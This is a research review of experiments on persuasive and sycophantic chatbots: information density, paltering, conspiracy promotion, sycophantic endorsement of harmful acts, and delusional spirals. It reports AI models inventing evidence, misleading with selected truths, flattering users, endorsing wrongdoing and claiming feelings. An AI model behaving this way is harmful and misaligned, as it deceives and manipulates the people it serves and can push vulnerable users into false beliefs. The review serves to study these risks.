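*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports experiments in which 19 language models argued with British adults about politics. The experiments covered 707 political positions and produced 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked to a model for about nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the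 difference, in percentage points, between their later ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers gave the model one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible. The information prompt told it to focus on facts and evidence. Others asked for storytelling, moral reframing (tying the position to the listener's own moral values) or deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views before offering any argument). The model was most persuasive with the information prompt, moving people 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. The next best prompt beat the basic prompt by only 1.37 points, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt.

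Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, true or false, and called the number its information density. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. By comparison, giving a model personal details about the listener added only 0.43 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the other prompts.

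Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. In fact-checking, 81% of all claims were rated accurate, but for the March version of GPT-4o the share was 62% under the information prompt and 78% under the others. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move people 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average combination moved people 9.4 points and made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it did not become significantly more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points.

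### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Until recently, chatbots seemed to persuade about as well as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between the two (*g* = 0.02, in standard deviations). Three of the seven studies used models from the GPT-3 family, which were already old.

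*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against much stronger opponents. The study ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Other persuaders were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

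| Human persuaders | Effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness did not rise significantly.

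The AI lost its lead only when the researchers held it to human message length and speed, which brought it level with the coached debaters. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. The restriction cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and participants' ratings fell most for how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

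The AI used fewer intensifying words and hedged less than the human persuaders, but adjusting for these differences did not reduce its persuasive lead. In 71% of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues had told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

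### Promoting conspiracy theories with true statements

If a chatbot persuades by supplying claims, it should become less persuasive when it can't use false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued either for or against it. On average, ordinary GPT-4o was about as persuasive when arguing for the theory, which raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, as when arguing against it, which lowered belief by 12.9.

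In the next experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Promotion then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11.0. One reason is that the model failed to promote the theory in about 15% of conversations, often because it started arguing against the theory once it began setting out accurate facts. But even when the model did as instructed, promotion had only 64% of its former effect, so falsehoods had accounted for part of that effect.

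Under the truth instruction, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 5.1 points. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A chatbot can stress suggestive facts, leave out the context that would explain them, or put two true statements side by side so that they imply something false. Leaving out context changes the information a reader receives, so a comparison that held the facts fixed would exclude it. Stress and arrangement are closer to wording. The experiment does not separate the effects of these techniques, but a fact-checker who checked each claim individually might find no errors.

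Newer models varied widely in their effect on belief when the researchers permitted them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23.2 points, and 41% of its claims were false. Grok 4 raised belief by 20.9 points, and 82% of its claims were false. Grok 4 was therefore no more persuasive despite having twice the share of false claims, though the two models differ in many other ways. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

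### Emotional and logical messages

AI messages with an emotional frame also seem to persuade less than logical, unemotional ones. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, attribute this finding to Simchon and colleagues (2024) and Bai and colleagues (2025).

However, part of this evidence concerns people's impressions. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes the study by Bai, Robb Willer and others, in which readers who did not know who had written each message credited the human ones with good use of stories and personal experience, and the AI ones with logical reasoning and clear facts. People can be wrong about what persuaded them, as the readers of the "beast" report were. The study also used early models. Hölbling and colleagues list its messages as the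 work of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, each under 200 words long. Clumsy emotional appeals by old models are weak evidence of how persuasive a moving text can be.

*Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) comes closer to holding the facts fixed. Researchers had a language model add emotion to bad arguments, such as the argument that vaccines are useless because flu vaccines sometimes fail. The model could change only the wording to make an argument more vivid or loaded, but it could insert one sentence to add a story or an image. Participants judged how convincing each argument was and which fallacies it contained. The study found that emotional framing made people worse at detecting fallacies. An inserted sentence may add a fact, so the wording changes are the cleaner test. If the result holds for them alone, emotional wording can weaken a reader's scrutiny even when it adds no evidence.

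Marusich and colleagues also varied style in an experiment that asked 320 people to make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course, and showed them GPT-4o's prediction. Some participants saw the prediction alone, and others saw it with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, all of similar length. The explanations led people to follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. But a more persuasive style had no meaningful effect on how often people decided correctly. In an exploratory analysis, the more persuasive explanations may have made it harder to tell good predictions from bad ones. Any effect of style was small, at least when people were judging a stranger's exam results and learned the right answer after each attempt.

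### How much the number of claims explains

These results are strong evidence that claims matter, but weaker evidence that wording does not. The correlation between information density and persuasion in the *Science* study was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be anywhere from very weak to almost perfect. Hackenburg and colleagues also randomised the instructions rather than the claims, and a model told to provide evidence may sound more confident and better organised as well as making more claims. Comparing prompts cannot show how much fluent prose persuades, because every prompt went to a fluent model. Even if fluency produced half of the basic prompt's 8.34 points, the comparison would not reveal it.

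One result in the same study suggests that persuasion depended on more than the number of claims. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which reply would persuade most, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at every turn, and sent the one with the highest score. With two open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At an average of 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims explain about 0.35 points, leaving nearly two points unexplained. The rate may be higher for these models, and the winning replies may have contained better claims rather than better phrasing. The researchers estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasion across all their conditions, and 75% among the models that AI companies had trained for release.

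The contest with the debaters raises a similar doubt. After coaching, the debaters made between four and five claims per conversation, judging from the reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and persuaded no better. If only the number of claims mattered, it should have been clearly more persuasive. The debaters apparently persuaded more with each claim, whether by choosing their claims better or by expressing them better.

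The advantage of the information prompt has not carried over to every newer model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared the same prompt with a plain request to persuade, in two experiments with 19,145 participants. They found that the information prompt had no overall advantage. In the second experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 20.4% of people with the plain prompt and 11.0% with the information prompt, measured against a control group. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 did somewhat better with the information prompt.

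Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to phone a state representative, had the strongest association with attitude change. But a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who already agrees, so the call to action could be a result of persuasion rather than its cause. Named sources and numbers had no detectable association with attitude change. This is a more serious problem for the claim that chatbots persuade mainly through facts, though it too is only a correlation.

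A large number of claims can also persuade without informing anyone, by acting as one of the cues in the elaboration likelihood model. A reader who receives 37 claims in a few minutes may conclude that the chatbot is an expert and stop checking. This effect would come from manner, and would be closer to Aristotle's persuasion through character than to proof. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish this explanation from two others. Each claim may add a little weight, or more claims may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular reader.

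Some of their results fit the idea of a cue. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. When more of their partner's claims were inaccurate, people were barely more likely to feel that it had made things up (*r* = 0.05). The researchers also suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less chance to argue back. Stanford GSB reports that Zakary Tormala and a colleague named Lu found people more receptive to an opposing message when told that it came from AI, because they thought AI was better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

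The durability of the effect points the other way, since opinions formed through cues should fade sooner. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, so the AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans had. But both remaining effects are so small that the comparison is too imprecise to settle the matter.

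The effects of style and facts are also hard to separate in practice, because chatbots tend to use both together. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, points out that the chatbots in an experiment by Lin and colleagues on the 2024 American presidential election most often used politeness and civility along with evidence and facts. The researchers had asked for a respectful, argument-based case, so the frequencies alone don't show whether voters would have accepted the same evidence from a rude chatbot.

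A comparison that holds the facts fixed could settle more than another count of claims. A model could present the same list of claims to two groups, in flat prose to one and in its most persuasive prose to the other, at the same length and speed. A third group could receive the same number of claims, half of them irrelevant. If the irrelevant claims worked nearly as well as the relevant ones, the number of claims would itself be persuading people. If the persuasive prose did better than the flat prose, the wording would have its own effect. The experiments with eight prompts could not answer either question because they varied the claims and the manner together.

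### Changing opinions and prompting action

Most of these experiments measured opinions, but critics of eloquence often worry about harmful acts. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to support causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants could sign a real petition by entering their name and email address on a separate website.

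In the second of two experiments, conversations with the chatbots raised the share of people who signed the petition by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers again compared eight strategies. The information prompt was among the best at changing people's opinion of the petition, but it raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. A prompt that combined all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act (implementation intentions) raised it by 21.2 points.

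The more people said they had learned from a type of conversation, the more it changed opinions (*r* = 0.85), but learning did not predict signing (*r* = −0.16). A strategy's effect on opinions was also not significantly correlated with its effect on signing, though with only eight strategies, the experiment could have missed a moderate correlation. Brief conversations increased signing under all eight strategies, with only 7.5 points between the best and the worst, so the experiment gives no reason to think that emotional language is especially good at producing action either.

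The people who changed their minds also tended to differ from the people who acted. Effects on opinion were concentrated among those who had not supported the cause, and effects on signing among those who already had. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the difference between persuading voters and mobilising them. The distinction matters for the man with the silent sister because he is already thinking of cutting her off, so he needs only urging to do it, not evidence that he should.

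In the donation experiment, the AI outperformed the canvassers by following an instruction to provide facts, but participants also rated it higher on all seven mechanisms the researchers asked about, including how strongly it stirred their emotions. The gaps were largest for planning the donation and building commitment, and smaller for information about what a gift would achieve. These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, but they still show that telling a model to give facts does not guarantee that people will experience the conversation as purely factual.

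In the conspiracy experiments too, a change in belief did not always bring a change in willingness to act. Costello and colleagues asked some participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Debunking made people much less willing to share posts in favour of the theory. Promoting the theory had little effect on willingness to share, even with models that had raised belief a good deal. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately accept. That caution would protect them less when the act is private, such as sending a message to one relative.

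### Paid surveys and ordinary life

How much of this persuasion occurs outside experiments is disputed. Researchers paid participants to discuss a policy for several minutes, and sceptics doubt that many people would otherwise choose to hear a machine argue at length about rail fares or planning law. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to messages varies far more than the messages' persuasiveness, so a highly persuasive chatbot that few people talk to might change little. Their follow-up also supports some caution, because besides the fall from 12.9 points to 1.9, the effect on donations had become undetectable after about four and a half months. The *Science* study found more persistence over a shorter period, with 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remaining after one month.

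However, people signed real petitions and gave away real money, though only small amounts. Campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange text messages with voters. Persuasion may not require a long conversation. In the *Science* study, a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, about two-thirds as far as a conversation did. *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which neither conversations nor tailored messages persuaded people more than one basic argument did. If that is right, the difficulty of holding people's attention protects them less than it appears to.

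Chatbots can also be persuasive outside political arguments, such as when people consult them for work. MIT Sloan reports on a study of 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, many of which asked the model to clarify or justify its suggestions. According to MIT Sloan, the model often responded with "persuasion bombing". This is a problem for any company that relies on staff to question an AI's advice.

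Neither side of this dispute has much evidence about people in distress. The participants were adults who had volunteered to talk about policy, and researchers could not ethically set a chatbot to persuade a suicidal person to give up hope. Averages may also hide larger effects on the people most at risk. The small benefit of personalisation in the *Science* study suggests that most people respond to political messages in much the same way. But Costello and colleagues found large differences in how far a chatbot could move people on conspiracy theories. The estimated gap in belief between being argued into a theory and being argued out of it was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 points for the most movable quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, while frequent users were harder to move.

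A chatbot also has fewer facts to use in arguments about private troubles. It can produce dozens of claims about immigration or the minimum wage that a listener has never heard, but when a man asks whether he should forgive his sister, all it knows about the situation is what he has typed, perhaps three or four facts he already knows. It could add some general claims about families and estrangement. But if it persuades him, it will probably do so by the way it describes and interprets his story, or by telling him that he is right.

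## Validation: what a chatbot's agreement does to people

Validation means telling a person that their feelings, beliefs or plans are right or justified. It usually combines a warm tone, an endorsement of the person's judgement, and a selection of facts that favours them. A chatbot could give the man whose sister has gone silent any one of these alone. "That sounds like a lonely spring" is warm but takes no side. "You would be right to cut her off" endorses his plan without warmth. "She hasn't called since March" is selective if he has also mentioned that he hasn't called her.

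Of tone, endorsement, and the selection of facts, only tone is purely a matter of wording. A flat paraphrase of "you were right" is still an endorsement, and the selection of facts changes what the reader knows. If the warm tone causes the harm, validation is a good example of harmful eloquence. If the endorsement or selection causes it, eloquence isn't the cause, though the harm is just as real and a filter for dangerous facts would be just as likely to miss it.

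In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate how the chatbot behaved. The ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. Readers tended to think well of excited chatbots and badly of obsequious ones, and had mixed reactions to uncritical agreement. None of the eight statements in the final scale covers facts that the chatbot left out, which would be hard to spot from a transcript.

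### How often chatbots take the user's side

Chatbots often approve of behaviour that most people would condemn. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. They used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer in every post, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

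One writer had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply, quoted by The Decoder, began with the verdict "No", called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable", and put the blame on the park by describing its failure to provide bins as unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 3,027 general requests for advice. Human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. In a third set, of 6,560 statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time on average. WYSU's *AI's a suck up* (2026) gives the example of someone who kept another person waiting on a video call for half an hour to watch them suffer. Some models called this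 hurtful, while others suggested that the user was setting a boundary.

These rates leave out replies that neither approved nor disapproved explicitly. A typical model took a clear position on only about 1,430 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of the full set. That may understate the problem, because a chatbot that helps with a plan without objecting to it seems to approve. The Reddit comparison has a different weakness, because the researchers chose posts that the voters had condemned, which set the human approval rate at zero. The 51% therefore measures how often chatbots disagree with strangers, and a friend who heard the same story might well have been lenient too.

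### The effect on people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, to see what this approval does. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the voters that it was wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they felt in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much a sycophantic reply changed these ratings compared with a critical one.

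| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, varying the supposed source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had opinions about what had happened. Even so, one short conversation left them 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had received critical replies from the chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. The researchers steered people towards ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts to limit distress, according to an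 earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). So nobody knows whether the effect is larger or smaller in a serious family rift.

The first experiment tested warmth by giving half the participants a friendly, informal reply that expressed emotion and the other half a neutral, machine-like one. The tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to repair the relationship. Judging from the margin of error on its other results, the experiment could probably have missed an effect of less than about a third of a point. Any such effect would be much smaller than that of the verdict itself, which made a difference of two points.

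This is evidence against the idea that wording makes validation harmful. It isn't conclusive, because a friendly manner is not the same as eloquence. The warm replies imitated a sympathetic person's speech, but nobody designed them to be memorable. Participants also read only one reply, about someone else's quarrel. Still, a plain statement that the person had done nothing wrong was enough to produce nearly all of the measured harm.

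Telling people that the reply came from an AI did not protect them either. In the second experiment, participants trusted the adviser more when they were told it was human, but the same words affected their judgement equally in both cases. People who thought the adviser was objective were influenced more. In their comments, participants often described sycophantic chatbots as fair or honest.

The experiments don't fully separate the effect of endorsement from the effect of what the replies included. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, so participants received a different account of the quarrel as well as a different verdict. Cheng and colleagues also compared endorsement only with criticism, because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Part of the gap may therefore come from critical chatbots making people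 humbler, rather than from sycophantic ones making them more stubborn.

### One-sided facts and pleasant agreement

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that separated facts from validation in political arguments. The 3,285 participants talked to chatbots about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. Some chatbots were instructed to affirm the participant's views and others to challenge them. Brief conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

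According to Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026), the third experiment used two kinds of sycophantic chatbots: some gave facts that supported the participant's side, and others validated the participant without giving any facts. The researchers divided the disagreeable chatbots in the same way. One-sided facts drove the changes in how extreme and certain participants' views were, while validation drove their enjoyment of the conversation. This fits the finding that chatbots persuade more when they make more factual claims.

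Disagreeable chatbots made attitudes less extreme and less certain. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) describes the same research more cautiously, saying that the explicitly sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots only sometimes shifted attitudes and that standard models had no effect. The instructions matter because most people don't use a chatbot that has been told to affirm everything.

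Enjoyment can still contribute to harm indirectly. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones, and saw the sycophantic ones as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Pleasant agreement may bring people back to a source of one-sided facts and make them less suspicious of it. In that case, validation would change beliefs little in any one conversation but more over months.

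### How agreement can mislead a perfect reasoner

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one-sided evidence can mislead even a careful person. It uses a mathematical model of an ideal Bayesian, a user who always applies Bayes' rule correctly. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and begins by giving each possibility a 50% probability. In the model, as in reality, vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps.

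1. The user voices an opinion, choosing it in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence, such as news reports. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. With probability π it gives a sycophantic reply, which is whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if the chatbot has to invent it. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
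4. The user updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot always picks at random and tells the truth.

A piece of evidence is 1.5 times as likely if the view it supports is true (3/5 against 2/5), so each reply multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. If she has received *n* more misleading replies than truthful ones, then

belief in the falsehood = 1.5^*n* / (1 + 1.5^*n*)

Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if this belief ever reaches 99%, which happens when *n* is 12. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of ever falling that far behind is (2/3)^12, or about 0.8%, because it would take a very unusual run of misleading news.

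A sycophantic chatbot changes the odds because the evidence it gives depends on what the user has just said. The table shows how often a reply supports the falsehood when the chatbot is impartial and when it is sycophantic in every round (π = 1).

| Chatbot | After she voices the false view | After she voices the true view |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% |
| Sycophantic, but may state only truths | 64% | 16% |
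| Sycophantic, and may invent evidence | 100% | 0% |

The 64% is the chance that at least one of the two pieces of evidence points the wrong way. A truthful sycophant reports that piece and omits the other. At the start, when the user is equally likely to voice either view, its replies support the falsehood 40% of the time on average, the same as an impartial chatbot's. But once she is more than 71% sure of the falsehood, most of the replies support it. She passes that point after receiving just three more replies that support the falsehood than replies that support the truth. She then voices the false view more often, receives more evidence for it and grows surer still. On these figures, about 15% of users would eventually become 99% sure of something false, even though the chatbot never lied to them.

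Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 levels of sycophancy. When the chatbot could invent evidence and was always sycophantic, half of the users spiralled into the false belief and half became just as sure of the true one, depending on their first few statements. Restricting the chatbot to truths reduced the number of spirals, but even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, there were significantly more than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invented evidence at random caused fewer spirals than one that invented it to support the user's opinion. The feedback between the user's opinion and the chatbot's replies therefore adds to the harm that false evidence does by itself.

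Warning the user helped only partly. In another version, the user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is from its replies. Spirals were much rarer in this version, and the risk was highest at moderate levels of sycophancy, because the user soon detects a chatbot that agrees with everything. A sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth did this user more harm than one that made things up, probably because carefully chosen truths leave fewer signs of bias.

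The model shows that sycophancy *can* mislead a rational person, but it doesn't measure how often this happens to real people. For 100 rounds, its user learns about vaccines only from the chatbot, never from a doctor or a friend. The chatbot validates her only by choosing or inventing evidence. It never praises her or says that she is right, and the result would be the same if it replied with a list of headlines.

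### A test with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied a similar process and then tried it on people. In their analysis, a user tells a chatbot her hypothesis, and the chatbot offers examples that would be typical if the hypothesis were true. She takes them for independent evidence. If *h* is any hypothesis, *d*₀ is what she knew beforehand and *d*₁ is the chatbot's example, then

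average of P(*h* given *d*₀ and *d*₁) = P(*h* given *d*₀)

This means that a large group of such users would be no closer to the truth, on average, after talking to the chatbot, because it draws its examples from their own guesses. Yet each user sees example after example that fits her guess and becomes surer of it.

In the experiment, 557 participants tried to work out a rule for sequences of three numbers. They saw 2-4-6, proposed a rule, said how likely it was to be right and then received further sequences from a chatbot. Most people's first idea is something like "numbers that go up by two". The actual rule was that all three numbers must be even. If the chatbot replies with 8-10-12, the sequence fits both the actual rule and the wrong guess, so the participant learns nothing from it.

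| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chose sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chose sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Ordinary GPT-5.1 thus had much the same effect as a chatbot instructed to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often, and most of those who didn't find it at least learned that they were wrong.

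A fifth group talked to a chatbot instructed to praise participants' thinking enthusiastically, but not told how to choose sequences. In this group 11.8% found the rule, which was no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. Again the choice of examples seems to matter more than the tone. However, the puzzle took about five minutes, and nobody had any stake in the answer. Uneven dropout may also have affected the comparison of confidence, because 16.1% of the random group left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

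### Delusional spirals

Some people have developed extraordinary beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. Chandra and colleagues recount the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. He came to suspect the chatbot was flattering him but continued to spiral, as the wary user in the model sometimes does. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 broadly similar cases, and lawsuits link some of them to deaths.

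The most detailed evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers defined 28 features and used a language model to look for them in the messages. In 37.5% of the chatbots' messages, the chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One chatbot told a user that his insight was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions of dollars. Chatbots often restated what the user had said, extended it a little, and then said it was unique and had enormous implications.

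Such messages combine all three parts of validation. They are warm, they endorse the user's idea, and they make claims about the world that are usually false. A dry statement that a man had discovered faster-than-light travel would be just as untrue, and he might be just as pleased to read it. But the logs also contain many messages whose effect is hard to attribute to any claim. All 19 users expressed affection for their chatbot, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed feelings or otherwise implied that it was sentient. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The chatbot's manner of speaking may have done a good deal to keep people in these conversations.

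The sample cannot show how common any of this is. Participants came from a support group, a survey that asked for people who had suffered harm, and journalists who had covered their stories. The researchers also excluded conversations that showed no sign of delusion. They had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, so nobody can tell whether 37.5% is unusual. The logs also don't establish what caused what, because a user who announces a cosmic discovery invites a reply about its significance. The coding is imperfect too, since the language model's decisions matched those of the majority of human raters in 77.9% of the 560 cases checked.

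### When a sycophantic chatbot improves decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann found that a chatbot can be measurably sycophantic and still make people's choices less one-sided. They gave about 1,500 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing savings, estimating a tax bill and judging a policy that would raise both incomes and inflation. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or talked for about three minutes to a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

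The ordinary version of the chatbot favoured whatever the participant was leaning towards. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported that choice, and it was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 tasks. If people simply followed this advice, those leaning towards a high number and those leaning towards a low one would move further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the change in the gap between the two groups:

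change in gap = effect on those leaning high − effect on those leaning low

The chatbot lowered the choices of people leaning high by 0.113 standard deviations and raised those of people leaning low by 0.103. This shrank the gap between the two groups by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the effect did not differ significantly between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer. Part of the effect may be noise, because random changes of mind also pull people together when there are only two options. When the researchers used people's certainty instead of their choices in the three two-option tasks, the effect fell to 0.13. The gap still shrank, whereas 82% of the 249 researchers who predicted the result thought the chatbot would push people apart.

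The likely explanation is that the chatbot's information outweighed its flattery. Although 62% of its considerations supported the participant, the other 38% did not, and participants were more likely to have overlooked those. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people may discount praise because they expect it, and that a little flattery may make people more willing to listen to an opposing argument. If so, pleasant wording sometimes improves a decision.

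They also tested a chatbot instructed to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. The share of its considerations that supported their leaning rose to 77%, and the gap between the two groups was no longer significantly different from the gap without a chatbot. So sycophancy pushed people apart, but only enough to cancel the benefit of the information. Across tasks, the share of supporting arguments was the best predictor of this effect and flattery the weakest. This agrees with Rathje and colleagues' result on one-sided facts and with the small role of tone in the quarrel experiments.

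### How these findings fit together

The studies mostly agree that people become more committed to their original position after talking to a more sycophantic chatbot than after talking to a less sycophantic one. This was true in the quarrels, the political arguments and the 30 tasks. The studies seem to contradict each other because Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no chatbot. A man might be less willing to apologise after a chatbot flatters him than after it criticises him. He might still be no more stubborn than if he hadn't used a chatbot, but nobody has measured this for quarrels.

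The harm from sycophancy probably also depends on the subject. Even biased advice about tax or investment tells most users something new, but a chatbot has few facts of its own about a private quarrel, so a sycophantic reply adds little information to offset its endorsement. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or self-regard is at stake.

Averages may hide harm here too. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a chatbot that always picks the most flattering truth leaves most users closer to the truth than they began, because real evidence still reaches them. The rest end up worse off than if they had never asked. An experiment that measures average choices could miss these users, as well as any effect that takes weeks to develop. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026)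 reports one such gradual effect.

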